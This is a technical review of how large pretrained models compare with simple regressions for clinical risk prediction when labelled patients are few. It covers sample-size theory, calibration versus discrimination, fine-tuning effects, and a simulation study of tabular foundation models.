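# Large pretrained models for clinical prediction when few labelled patients are available

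## The problem: predicting outcomes from few labelled patients

A clinical prediction model is an equation or algorithm that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results, to estimate the probability of a health outcome. A diagnostic model estimates how likely it is that the patient has a condition now, while a prognostic model estimates how likely a later event is, such as death within 30 days. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the reporting guideline for such models, lists the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and the Gail model for breast cancer as well-known examples. Doctors use the estimates to decide whom to refer for further tests and when to start treatment.

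Most of these models are regressions. For a yes-or-no outcome, developers usually choose logistic regression, which multiplies each predictor by a coefficient and adds up the products. The sum is the log-odds of the outcome, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the patient's risk. A risk of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and a risk of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to log-odds of about −1.4. To find the coefficients, a developer needs past patients whose outcomes are on record. In machine learning, the recorded outcome is called a label, and a patient who has one is a labelled patient.

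### Where labels come from

Some labels can be taken directly from a hospital's database, which shows who died, who came back within 30 days and who stayed longer than a week. A large centre quickly accumulates many of these labels. In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) used prediction tasks with 5,000 to over 2 million records each, from Columbia University's medical centre and a public intensive-care database.

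Diagnoses are harder to label. According to *RELEAP* (2025), a paper on choosing which charts to label, health records rarely show directly whether a patient has a given disease. They contain billing codes, prescriptions, lab values and notes, and a code for anaphylaxis may only mean that a doctor wanted to rule it out. Someone who knows the disease has to read the chart and decide whether the patient has it.

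Labelling patients by expert chart review is slow. In *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (2025), four trained reviewers spent six months on a short list of variables for 100 of the study's 1,000 patients. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, report about 1,025 physician hours for 1,366 breast cancer cases, or 45 minutes each. Expert-labelled samples therefore tend to be small even when the patients are not especially rare. *Using binary silver labels in electronic health records-based computable phenotyping algorithms* (2026) relies on 145 chart-reviewed encounters for anaphylaxis, 58 of them true cases. For acute pancreatitis, it relies on 386 reviewed events out of 1,843 candidates, with 179 true cases.

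Instead of reviewing charts by hand, researchers can use "silver" labels, which are proxies such as the number of times a diagnosis code or the name of the disease appears in a patient's record. *Performance of weakly-supervised electronic health record-based phenotyping methods in rare-outcome settings* (2026) describes silver labels as imperfect but workable for large populations. However, a model trained directly on a proxy tends to reproduce the proxy's errors.

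Language models are now also reducing the time experts spend on labelling. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), four clinicians needed a median of 9.4 minutes per patient by hand and 3.6 minutes when they corrected a language model's draft. Their accuracy rose from 68% to 89%. Kang and colleagues reviewed 1,734 cases in 96 physician hours with a language model, though the comparison with manual review somewhat favours the model, since the manual review covered 89 variables and the model 31.

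Even when records can be read faster, a rare disease has few patients, and a single hospital has only the cases it treats. In *EHRSHOT*, Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) present a small public benchmark from Stanford. Its celiac disease task has 48 positive patients among the 1,392 for training and 13 positive patients in the test set. They acknowledge that so few positive test patients make it hard even to measure how good a model is.

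### Events matter more than patients

A hospital with 5,000 labelled patients may still have a small dataset. For a yes-or-no outcome, *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020) approximates the effective sample size as roughly the number of patients with the outcome (the events) or the number without it, whichever is smaller. If 1% of the 5,000 patients have the outcome, the dataset contains 50 events. A dataset of 400 patients, 25% of whom have the outcome, contains 100 events and is effectively larger for most purposes.

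When deaths are rare, the precision of a comparison between patients who die and patients who survive depends mostly on the number of deaths. Suppose a developer estimates the average difference in a blood value between the two groups. If the value has the same variance in both, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to 1/deaths + 1/survivors. With 50 deaths and 4,950 survivors, that sum is 0.0202. Doubling the survivors lowers it only to 0.0201, while doubling the deaths lowers it to 0.0102 and reduces the standard error by 29%.

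*Preoperative Inflammatory Markers and Sonographic Free Peritoneal Fluid*, a study of perforated appendicitis, is a typical case. It had 142 children but only 27 perforations, so the investigators limited their model to three coefficients, nominally nine perforations for each. They point out that they chose one of the three predictors from four candidates using the same data. Counting all six predictors they tried, there were only 4.5 perforations for each.

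Too few events per coefficient lead to overfitting, in which the coefficients reflect chance patterns in the sample. According to Riley and colleagues, the model's predictions for new patients are then too extreme, too close to 1 for people at above-average risk and too close to 0 for people below it. Penalties that shrink the coefficients help, but the right amount of shrinkage has to be estimated from the same small sample. Many developers don't seem to consider whether they have enough data. Most AI studies in healthcare give no reason for their sample size, according to Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility*.

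### Four kinds of pretrained model

A pretrained model, or foundation model, is meant to do most of its learning before it is given labels for a task. A developer first trains a large network on a broad body of data without those labels, then adapts it to many tasks. The models used for clinical prediction differ mainly in the data used for that first stage of training.

Record models learn from the diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and lab tests coded in health records, arranged in order of time. Wornow and colleagues released CLMBR-T-base, a record model with 141 million parameters that was trained to predict the next code in the timelines of 2.57 million Stanford patients. MOTOR, also a record model, was trained to predict the time until future events, across about 8,000 medical codes. Neither task needs human labelling, because the later part of each record provides the answers for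 the earlier part.

Language models learn from text, most of it not medical. To get a prediction, a developer rewrites the patient's record as text and asks the model to estimate the patient's risk. Pham, Nguyen Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, compare the main approaches to health records and caution that this one depends heavily on how the developer words the prompt. Converting the record to text can also hide clinically relevant structure.

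Tabular foundation models are pretrained on simulated tables, not medical data. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained their model TabPFN on around 100 million artificial datasets. For each dataset, a program draws a random causal graph, passes random noise through it, picks some points in the graph as columns and one as the outcome, and then hides some of the outcomes. The network is trained to predict the hidden outcomes. This produces a general method for predicting one column of a fairly small table (up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns) from the others. Because the training includes no medical data, TabPFN can learn that a high lactate is a bad sign only from the user's own labelled patients.

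Image encoders are neural networks pretrained on large collections of everyday photographs or medical images such as X-rays and tissue slides. An encoder turns an image into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which a much smaller model can then use instead of the pixels.

### Adapting them, and what they compete against

A linear probe is the least computationally demanding way to adapt a record model or an image encoder. The developer keeps the pretrained weights fixed and fits a logistic regression to the model's outputs. Each record model in the comparison by Jeanselme and colleagues turns a patient's history into 768 numbers. The regression has a coefficient for each number, which is a lot for a hospital with 50 events, so it needs a penalty that holds the coefficients near zero. Jeanselme and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by cross-validation, fitting on four fifths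 of the labelled patients, checking on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth had been used for checking.

Fine-tuning also uses the labelled patients' data to update some or all of the pretrained weights. This can fit the model more closely to the task, but it takes far more computing and may adjust over a hundred million weights based on the same few events.

TabPFN normally requires no fitting by the user. The model takes the labelled table and the new patients together and returns predictions in a single pass, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and language models can do something similar when the prompt contains a few solved cases.

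Zero-shot prediction uses no patients labelled for the task. A language model receives a description of the patient and a question. Some record models can also make zero-shot predictions by generating many possible continuations of a patient's record and counting how many contain the outcome. The language model method has no step that adjusts the predicted risks to how common the outcome is at the hospital.

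Large pretrained models are compared with a simple baseline trained only on the task's own labelled patients. The baseline is usually logistic regression or boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The common programs for boosted trees are LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost, which Pham and colleagues describe as still strong for predicting clinical outcomes.

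The simple methods differ widely in how many inputs they use. A logistic regression on five predictors that clinicians picked has six coefficients. In tests on health records, logistic regression is often fitted to counts of every code in the patient's history, which can mean thousands of columns, most of them zero for any one patient. A linear probe is also a logistic regression, fitted to the pretrained model's representations, so part of the comparison is between two sets of inputs rather than between a simple method and a complicated one.

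### Measuring ranking and measuring risk

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

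The AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every possible cut-off. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, and recall is the share of true cases that the model flags. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the event rate, so a value of 0.30 is far better than guessing for an outcome that affects 1% of patients but no better than guessing for one that affects 30%. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) advise against using the AUPRC because it has no clear interpretation and leaves out the patients whom a model correctly does not flag. Studies of pretrained models still often report it.

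Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risks. For example, about 20% of patients given a risk of 20% should have the outcome. The crudest check is calibration in the large, which compares the average predicted risk with the event rate. One measure of it is the ratio of observed to expected events, which is ideally 1. Another is the calibration intercept, which is ideally 0. This is the constant one would have to add to every patient's predicted log-odds to make the average predicted risk match the event rate.

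The calibration slope concerns the spread of the predictions. To get it, one fits the equation

log-odds of the outcome = α + β × (predicted log-odds)

to a set of patients, and β is the slope. The ideal is 1. Below 1 the predicted risks are too extreme, as after overfitting, and above 1 they are too modest.

Van Calster and colleagues give the example of the ADNEX model, which distinguishes malignant from benign ovarian tumours, in 894 women. Its AUROC of 0.91 and calibration slope of 0.93 were both good, meaning that it ranked the patients well and the spread of its predicted risks was roughly right. But the predicted risks were too low overall, with 23% more cancers than the model predicted.

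Two other measures average the absolute gap between predicted and observed risk. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups patients by predicted risk, often into ten groups, and averages the gaps across groups, weighted by group size. The integrated calibration index (ICI) estimates observed risk with a smoothed curve and averages the gaps across patients. The ECE depends on how patients are grouped and the ICI on the smoothing method, and neither shows whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. A model can also score well on them without being useful. If 1% of patients have the outcome, a model that gives everyone a risk of zero has an ECE of 0.01. A model that gives everyone the event rate has an ECE of zero but cannot rank patients by risk.

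### What happens when every log-odds doubles

Doubling every patient's log-odds squares the odds. If a model's risks were all correct before this change, a patient with a true risk of 20% has odds of 1/4, which become 1/16, a risk of 1 in 17 or about 6%. A patient with a true risk of 80% has odds of 4, which become 16, a risk of 16 in 17 or about 94%.

| Correct risk | Risk after doubling the log-odds |
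| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 94.1% |
| 95% | 99.7% |

The change leaves the ranking of patients the same, so the AUROC does not change. With 500 patients at a true risk of 20% and 500 at 80%, it is 0.80 both before and after. The calibration slope falls from 1 to 0.5 because the new log-odds are twice the true ones. The ECE rises from 0 to 14 percentage points. Calibration in the large is still perfect in this example because the errors cancel, so the altered model predicts 500 events and 500 occur.

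The cancelling happens only because the mix is even, and most clinical outcomes are rarer than that. Among 800 patients with a 5% risk and 200 with a 20% risk, there will be about 80 events, but the altered model predicts 14. Doctors often use a 10% risk of malignancy as the threshold for more extensive surgery on an ovarian tumour. The altered model would give a woman whose true risk is 20% a predicted risk of 6%, below that threshold, even though it has exactly the same AUROC as the correct model.

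Slopes this low occur in practice. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four published covid-19 models on patients in low- and middle-income countries and found slopes of 0.37, 0.55, 0.79 and 0.85. The usual remedy is recalibration, which fits α and β on a sample of local patients and uses them to correct every prediction. In the doubled example, this fully corrects the risks. But recalibration needs its own labelled patients and cannot improve the ranking of patients by risk.

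### Two claims to test

The argument for pretrained models is that they need fewer labelled patients. A network pretrained on millions of records has already learned which codes tend to occur together and in what order, so a few hundred labelled patients should be enough to adapt it to a new outcome. If so, a pretrained model should predict better than a simple baseline given the same small set of labels, or equally well with fewer.

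The opposing claim is that a simple model is safer when samples are small. Fifty events are enough to estimate only a handful of coefficients, and a model with few coefficients is less prone to fitting noise and predicting extreme risks. The two claims could both be true, because pretraining might improve the ranking of patients by risk while the simple model gives more trustworthy risk estimates. Each claim therefore needs separate tests of discrimination and calibration.

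## What statistical theory predicts for small samples

### Why few patients lead to extreme risks

Logistic regression finds the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Some differences between the patients who died and those who survived are real and others are due to chance. The fitting procedure cannot separate the two, so every fitted coefficient is the true effect plus a chance error.

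In a new patient these errors add up, so the predicted log-odds equal the true log-odds plus an error unrelated to the patient's actual risk. If the true log-odds have a variance of 1 across patients and the errors add a variance of 0.25, the predictions have a variance of 1.25. The highest predictions are partly the result of upward errors, so those patients' true log-odds are on average closer to the middle. The calibration slope is about 1/1.25, or 0.8.

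The error variance grows with the number of coefficients and shrinks with the number of patients. If the predictors are uncorrelated, have a variance of 1 and have only modest effects, each coefficient contributes roughly

1 / (n × event rate × (1 − event rate)).

With 500 patients and an event rate of 10%, this comes to 1/45. Eight coefficients contribute 0.18, which lowers the slope to about 0.85 if the true log-odds again have a variance of 1. With 200 patients, they contribute 0.44 and the slope is about 0.69. This rough estimate is slightly below the median slopes of 0.72 to 0.75 that Ebrahim (2026) measured for a lightly penalised logistic regression at that sample size and event rate in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*.

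*Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage* (2025) points out that yes-or-no outcomes carry much less information than continuous ones, and that the usual estimates of logistic regression coefficients are biased as well as noisy. The bias is away from zero, so it also makes the predicted risks more extreme.

Small samples harm ranking less than calibration. In the example with a slope of 0.8, the predicted and true log-odds still have a correlation of 0.89, and recalibration could correct the spread of the predicted risks.

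### Riley's sample-size criteria

Riley, Snell and colleagues, in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, turned this reasoning into a formula for the number of patients a regression needs. They work with a shrinkage factor S, the number by which one would have to multiply all the coefficients to undo the overfitting. It is the calibration slope one should expect in new patients. An older approximation gives it as

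S ≈ 1 − p / LR,

where p is the number of parameters the developer considered, not counting the intercept. LR is the likelihood ratio statistic, which measures how much better the model fits the data than a model that gives everyone the event rate. A predictor that is pure noise raises LR by about 1 on average, so p / LR is roughly the share of the apparent fit that chance alone would produce.

LR in turn depends on the number of patients and the strength of the predictors. It equals −n ln(1 − R²), where R² is the Cox-Snell R², a relative of the familiar "share of variance explained". The R² in the development data is too flattering, so Riley and colleagues replace it with R²/S, where R² now stands for the value expected in new patients. Rearranging gives

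n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)).

The target is an expected calibration slope of S = 0.9. With R² = 0.1, the logarithm is −0.1178 and the denominator is 0.01178, so each parameter requires about 85 patients. A regression with 8 parameters needs about 680 patients. An unpenalised linear probe on 768 features, the width of a record model's output, would need about 65,000. With only 300 patients, the same formula gives the 8-parameter model an expected slope of 0.80.

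| R² expected in new patients | 8 parameters | 20 parameters | 768 parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1,400 | 3,500 | 134,400 |
| 0.1 | 680 | 1,700 | 65,200 |
| 0.2 | 320 | 800 | 30,600 |

The required sample size depends heavily on R², which the developer has to guess in advance. For yes-or-no outcomes, R² cannot reach 1. Riley and colleagues give a maximum of 0.48 when 10% of patients have the outcome and 0.11 when 1% do, so an R² of 0.1 is ordinary in the first case but close to the maximum in the second. In one example, they use 15% of the maximum as a cautious guess. With that guess and a 1% outcome, a model with 8 parameters needs about 4,300 patients, of whom 43 have the outcome.

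Besides meeting the shrinkage criterion, the sample should be large enough to estimate the overall event rate to within 5 percentage points, and to keep the model's apparent fit from exceeding its real fit by more than 0.05 on a rescaled R². A criterion added later limits the average error in the predicted risks. Usually the shrinkage criterion requires the most patients. For a model of pre-eclampsia with 30 parameters and an event rate of 5%, it requires 5,249 women, while 544 would keep the average error within 5 percentage points, which is still a large error when the average risk is only 5%.

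Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025) report in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* that even the larger number can be too small when the predictors are strong. To reach the intended slope, developers may need 20% more patients than the formula recommends at an AUROC of 0.80, 50% more at 0.85 and twice as many at 0.90. The formula also controls only the average slope across many hypothetical samples, whereas a hospital has just one sample. In simulations with an AUROC of 0.70 and a 10% event rate, Pavlou and colleagues chose the sample size to give a typical slope of 0.9. With 12 predictors, 73% of samples gave a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. With 4 predictors, only 54% did, because the recommended sample was so small. Raising the 54% to 80% took 2.7 times as many patients. Having few coefficients therefore does not automatically make a model safe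 to develop on very few patients.

### How penalties loosen the requirement

The figure of 65,000 patients applies to regression without a penalty, which is unsuitable for 768 features and a few hundred patients. With fewer patients than features, such a regression can generally separate patients with the outcome from those without it perfectly, so its coefficients grow without limit.

Ridge regression, a common penalised form, penalises large coefficients, so a coefficient moves far from zero only if the data strongly support it. This reduces the effective number of parameters. Each independent direction in the data counts as d / (d + λ) of a parameter, where d is the amount of information the sample holds about that direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. The outputs of a large network tend to overlap heavily, so most of the information may lie in a few directions. In an invented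 example with 768 features, 20 directions have d = 900, the other 748 have d = 1, and λ is 100. The 20 strong directions count for 18 parameters and the 748 weak ones for about 7, so the 768 features behave like about 25 parameters. At 85 patients per parameter, the required sample is closer to 2,000 patients than to 65,000, but this is only a rough guide because the formula behind the figure of 85 assumes no penalty.

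The penalty shrinks real effects as well as noise in weak directions, those along which patients' representations vary little. In the invented case, it shrinks a real effect in a weak direction to about 1% of its size. A linear probe with a ridge penalty therefore predicts well when the outcome depends on the main ways in which the representations differ, and poorly when it depends on minor differences.

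Choosing λ from the same few patients is also a problem. Riley and colleagues describe how a model that looks excellent by luck appears to need little shrinkage, so the most misleading samples get the least correction. But in the smallest samples simulated in *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning*, ordinary ridge and lasso (a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero) tended to shrink too much, and their slopes varied more from sample to sample than those of unpenalised regression. Developers usually choose the penalty that minimises prediction error in cross-validation, which may not give the best calibration. Theory therefore gives no reason to expect a linear probe's predicted risks to be accurate without further adjustment, even when it ranks patients well.

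### How many events flexible methods need

Before Riley's formula, most developers relied on a rule of thumb that called for at least 10 patients with the outcome for each predictor, known as 10 events per variable. The rule came from simulations in the 1990s that mainly examined the coefficients, not the accuracy of the predicted risks. The formula shows why no single number can work for every model. With 20 parameters and R² = 0.1, it requires 1,698 patients, which means 8.5 events per parameter if the event rate is 10% and 25.5 if it is 30%. Riley and colleagues applied the formula to plans for real models and got 4.8 events per parameter for a diagnostic model of Chagas disease and 23 for a model of recurrent blood clots.

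The best-known attempt to extend the rule to machine learning is a simulation by van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*. They used three groups of patients: 1,282 with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury. They copied each group 6 to 20 times to make a large artificial population, then fitted five methods to it: logistic regression, a single decision tree, a support vector machine, a neural network and a random forest (an average of many trees). They used each fitted model in turn to generate new outcomes, so each method had the advantage once of predicting outcomes generated by its own kind of model. They then trained all five methods on samples of increasing size from one half of the population, 100 times per size, and tested them on the other half.

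The study measured "data hungriness" as the number of events per variable at which the AUROC in the training sample exceeded the AUROC in the test half by less than 0.01. Logistic regression generally needed 20 to 50 events per variable, although it needed 55 to 127 in the cancer data. The random forest, support vector machine and neural network often still had a gap larger than 0.01 with more than 200 events per variable. In the cancer data, the random forest needed 850 even when a random forest had generated the outcomes.

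The study is still widely cited as showing that flexible methods need ten times as much data, but its measure puts random forests at a disadvantage. A forest nearly memorises its training sample, so its AUROC there is close to 1 however well it predicts for new patients. Van der Ploeg and colleagues note that the forests did about as well as logistic regression in the test half. The copying of patients is a weakness in the opposite direction, since copies of the same patient could land in both halves and raise the test score of a model that memorises. The study measured only discrimination.

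Later work supports a milder version of the claim. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* compared boosted trees with logistic regression on two trauma registries. In the American registry, logistic regression gave stable results from 25 events per parameter, while XGBoost needed 1,000, and at that size the two hardly differed. In the Swedish registry, the median difference between the two models was zero at every sample size. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) applied eight published approaches to three clinical cases and found that machine learning needed 5 to 10 times as many patients as logistic regression on average. For logistic regression with 10 predictors, the estimates ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients, depending on the approach and the target. They rose above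 20,000 in some cases where the true relationship did not have the form the regression assumed, and a regression of the wrong form may never reach the best possible performance.

These counts don't apply directly to a pretrained model. If the 141 million weights of a health-record model stay fixed, none of them count towards p, and TabPFN fits no coefficients to the user's patients. The relevant measure is how much the predictions would change if the hospital had labelled a different few hundred patients.

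### Pretraining as prior knowledge

A model's average error on new patients has three parts. The first is the unpredictability of the outcome itself, which no model can remove. The second is variance, the error that comes from training on one particular sample, which falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labelled patients. The third, often called bias, is the error that would remain even with unlimited labels because the model cannot express the true relationship.

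Pretraining reduces the variance. If a network has already learned that a certain mix of prescriptions, lab tests and visits indicates failing kidneys, it can represent this as a direction in its output, and the labelled patients are needed only to estimate how strongly that direction predicts death. A regression on the raw codes has to estimate a separate coefficient for each code in that mix.

The simplest form of this idea is much older than foundation models. A hospital that adopts a published risk score and changes only its intercept uses the original study as prior knowledge. Riley and colleagues explain that the local sample then needs only to be large enough to estimate the overall event rate. For an event rate of about 10% and a margin of error of 5 percentage points, that is 139 patients. Rescaling all the coefficients by a common factor adds one more parameter to estimate.

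Prior knowledge does harm when it leaves out information the new task needs. Suppose a record model compresses two patients' histories into the same 768 numbers, although only one history contains a rare blood test result. Any linear probe on those numbers will give both patients the same risk, however many labels it is trained on. Such losses are most likely for rare conditions. A record model that learns by predicting the next code minimises its average error over all codes, and a pattern that helps with one code in 100,000 hardly changes that average. Common illnesses and routine care will take up most of the 768 numbers. A developer can restore the lost detail by adding the original codes alongside the model's output or by fine-tuning the model, but both require estimating more parameters from the few labelled patients.

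### Learning curves that cross

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of labelled patients, n. In an invented example, the error, excluding irreducible noise, is 0.010 + 2/n for a pretrained model and 0.002 + 6/n for a simple baseline. The pretrained model has lower variance but a larger error that remains however many patients are added. The curves cross where 0.008 = 4/n, at n = 500, so the pretrained model has a lower error than the baseline below 500 patients and a higher error above.

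| Labelled patients | Pretrained model | Simple baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.062 |
| 250 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

The crossing point is sensitive to the lasting error. If better pretraining lowers the lasting error from 0.010 to 0.004, the curves cross at 2,000 patients instead of 500. If the error falls to 0.002, the curves never cross and the pretrained model stays ahead.

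The roles can also be reversed. A logistic regression on five predictors that clinicians chose has very little to estimate, probably less than even a penalized linear probe on 768 features. The regression would then have the smaller variance but more of the error that remains however many labels are added, so it would outperform the probe only when labels are few. Both claims about small samples are therefore consistent with the theory, and which one holds depends on the baseline as well as on the pretrained model. The number of labels at which the better model changes may also differ between discrimination and calibration.

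A hospital can't easily work out its own crossing point from a pilot sample. The usual method is to fit a curve to results at small sample sizes and extend it, but the accuracy of such extensions varies, according to Shamsutdinova and colleagues. The only way to find where real curves cross is to train both models on increasing numbers of labels.

### Networks trained on simulated tables

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN belong to a family called prior-fitted networks, for which the link between pretraining and prior knowledge is mathematically exact. Pham and colleagues write the training objective as

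L = E[ −log q(y | x, D) ].

Here D is a simulated table with its outcomes visible, x is another row from the same simulation, y is that row's hidden outcome, and q is the probability the network assigns to y. E is the average over all the tables the simulator can produce. When the network gives an event a probability of 80%, the loss is 0.22 if the event occurs and 1.61 if it does not.

Suppose the hidden outcome is an event in 30% of the simulated cases in which the network receives the same D and x. If the network predicts a probability of q, its average loss over these cases is −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.3. The best possible network therefore predicts the true share of events among all simulated cases with the same D and x. In Bayesian statistics, this share is called the posterior predictive probability. It averages the predictions of every mechanism the simulator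 might have used, giving more weight to those that fit the visible table well. Hollmann and colleagues describe TabPFN as approximating Bayesian prediction, with the collection of simulated datasets as the prior.

This property helps with small samples because many mechanisms fit a table with few rows, and their predictions partly cancel, which keeps the predicted risks moderate. But the guarantee holds only on average over the simulator's tables, so the risks may still be wrong at a particular hospital.

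A very simple simulator, which generates tables without predictors, shows what can go wrong. If it draws the event rate uniformly from 0% to 100%, the Bayesian estimate after 10 patients and no events is 1/12, or about 8%. This is more sensible than 0%, but far too high if the true rate is 1%. With 1,000 patients and 10 events, the estimate is 11/1,002, or 1.1%, because the data now outweigh the prior. If the simulator instead draws only rates above 5%, the estimate never drops below 5%, however many patients the hospital adds.

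A real network only approximates the Bayesian answer, and it was trained only on simulated tables. If a hospital table has an unusual structure, such as lab values that are missing because the doctor saw no reason to order the test, the network's output may not match the Bayesian answer under any sensible prior, and adding patients may not correct the error. The training objective also does not prepare the network for a change of population, since the visible and hidden rows come from the same simulated table. On real data, Ebrahim found no model that withstood a change in event rate.

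There is some evidence that simulated tables leave out something useful. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes one version of the network trained only on simulated tables and another trained further on 43 real ones. The second did better on a public benchmark that shared no datasets with those 43. The benchmark covers many fields besides medicine, so the gain for clinical tables might be larger or smaller.

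### How fine-tuning can damage a pretrained model

Fine-tuning may recover what pretraining discarded, but it can also destroy useful knowledge, as Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Their theory uses a network simple enough to analyse. Its prediction is v·(Bx), where the matrix B turns the input x into pretrained features and v is a new final layer that turns those features into the prediction.

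At the start of fine-tuning, the final layer v has random values and the predictions are poor. Each training step changes B by an amount proportional to the prediction error, to v and to the training patient's x. The early steps are therefore large, and they change good features in directions set by the random v. They also change B only for the kinds of input that occur in the labelled sample. The final layer then adapts to the altered features, but a patient who differs from the labelled ones still gets the old features, which no longer match that layer. Testing on patients from the same source may not reveal this damage. A few hundred patients from one hospital cover few of the ways in which patients can differ, so the risk is greatest when the model moves to another hospital.

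Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten image datasets, none of them medical. Compared with a linear probe, fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate on images like those in training and 7 points less accurate on images from a different source. Their remedy was to fit a linear probe first and start fine-tuning from there, so that v starts with reasonable values and the early errors are small. This beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on images like the training ones and by 10 points on those from a different source.

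Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, later examined the same remedy in language models. They found that the probing stage makes the final layer's weights large, which helps preserve the pretrained features but can worsen calibration. Dividing all the log-odds by a constant corrects this. For a yes-or-no outcome, this amounts to correcting the calibration slope. They also analysed low-rank adaptation, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824. That is still far more than a hospital could estimate from 50 events without other constraints, so the method relies on a good starting point and on stopping the training early.

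## A simulation in which every patient's true risk is known

A hospital observes only whether a patient died or survived, not the patient's true risk, so anyone checking a predicted risk of 10% has to gather many patients with similar predictions and count the deaths. If 1,000 patients who all have a true risk of about 10% are split into ten groups of 100, the death rate in a group will typically miss 10% by about 2.4 percentage points by chance alone. Even a perfect model would therefore have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.024, and good models often differ in ECE by less than that. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) calls the true calibration error "notoriously hard" to estimate.

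Using many datasets helps only partly. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods on 160 real classification datasets with at most 5,000 test cases each. Its ECE, which measures the calibration of the predicted class's probability, had a median of 0.0184 for TabPFN-3.5, 0.0210 for TabICLv2 (a similar tabular foundation model) and 0.0289 for tuned XGBoost. But a perfectly calibrated model that was right nine times out of ten would still score around 0.01 on 5,000 cases, and more on smaller test sets. The comparison also omits logistic regression.

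Ebrahim avoided the noise by simulating the patients. A formula gives each simulated patient a true risk, and a random draw decides whether the patient has the outcome. The models receive only the outcomes, as they would in a hospital, but Ebrahim compared their predictions with the true risks. The true calibration slope comes from fitting the usual equation with each patient's true risk in place of the 0 or 1 outcome. The true ICI is the average gap between the predictions and a smoothed curve of the true risks. A model that predicts the true risk itself has a slope of exactly 1 and, because of smoothing error, a true ICI between 0.001 and 0.004.

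Knowing each patient's true risk also makes it possible to measure how often an ordinary validation misses miscalibration. Ebrahim ran 11 statistical tests of calibration on the simulated outcomes, using 1,000 or 3,334 patients at a time. When the true ICI was 0.01, the most sensitive test detected the miscalibration 56% of the time. That test uses the patients' predictors as well as the predictions and outcomes. The best tests that use only predictions and outcomes detected it about 40% of the time.

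### The models and the simulated patients

Ebrahim tested three tabular foundation models from 2026 with their default settings. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists "calibrated predictive distributions from a single forward pass" among the model's features. TabICLv2 has about 28 million parameters, and Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues pretrained it on roughly 35 million simulated tables (*TabICLv2*, 2026). Mitra-v2 has 77 million parameters and also learned only from simulated data, according to Amazon's *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026).

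The main comparator was Firth logistic regression with intercept correction, or FLIC. Firth's penalty removes most of the small-sample bias in the coefficients and keeps them finite when the predictors separate the events perfectly. It also pulls predicted risks towards 50%, which makes them too high on average when events are rare. The correction therefore resets the intercept so that the average predicted risk equals the event rate in the sample. Ebrahim also ran ordinary and ridge logistic regression, LightGBM, and a generalized additive model, which fits a smooth curve to each continuous predictor.

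In the 48 core scenarios, each patient has two yes-or-no predictors and six continuous ones, one of which is pure noise. The scenarios combine four outcome shapes with event rates of 3%, 10% and 30% and development samples of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients. In the simplest shape, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the predictors, as logistic regression assumes. The other shapes add smooth curves, add interactions between predictors, or change the function that turns the sum into a risk. FLIC includes none of these changes, so its form is correct only for the simplest shape.

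Even ranking these patients by their true risks gives an AUROC of only about 0.80. Riley's criteria would require between 323 and 1,845 patients, depending on the scenario. The smallest samples are far below that, since 200 patients at a 3% event rate include about six events. Ten stress scenarios add difficulties such as extreme predictor values or 22 columns of noise.

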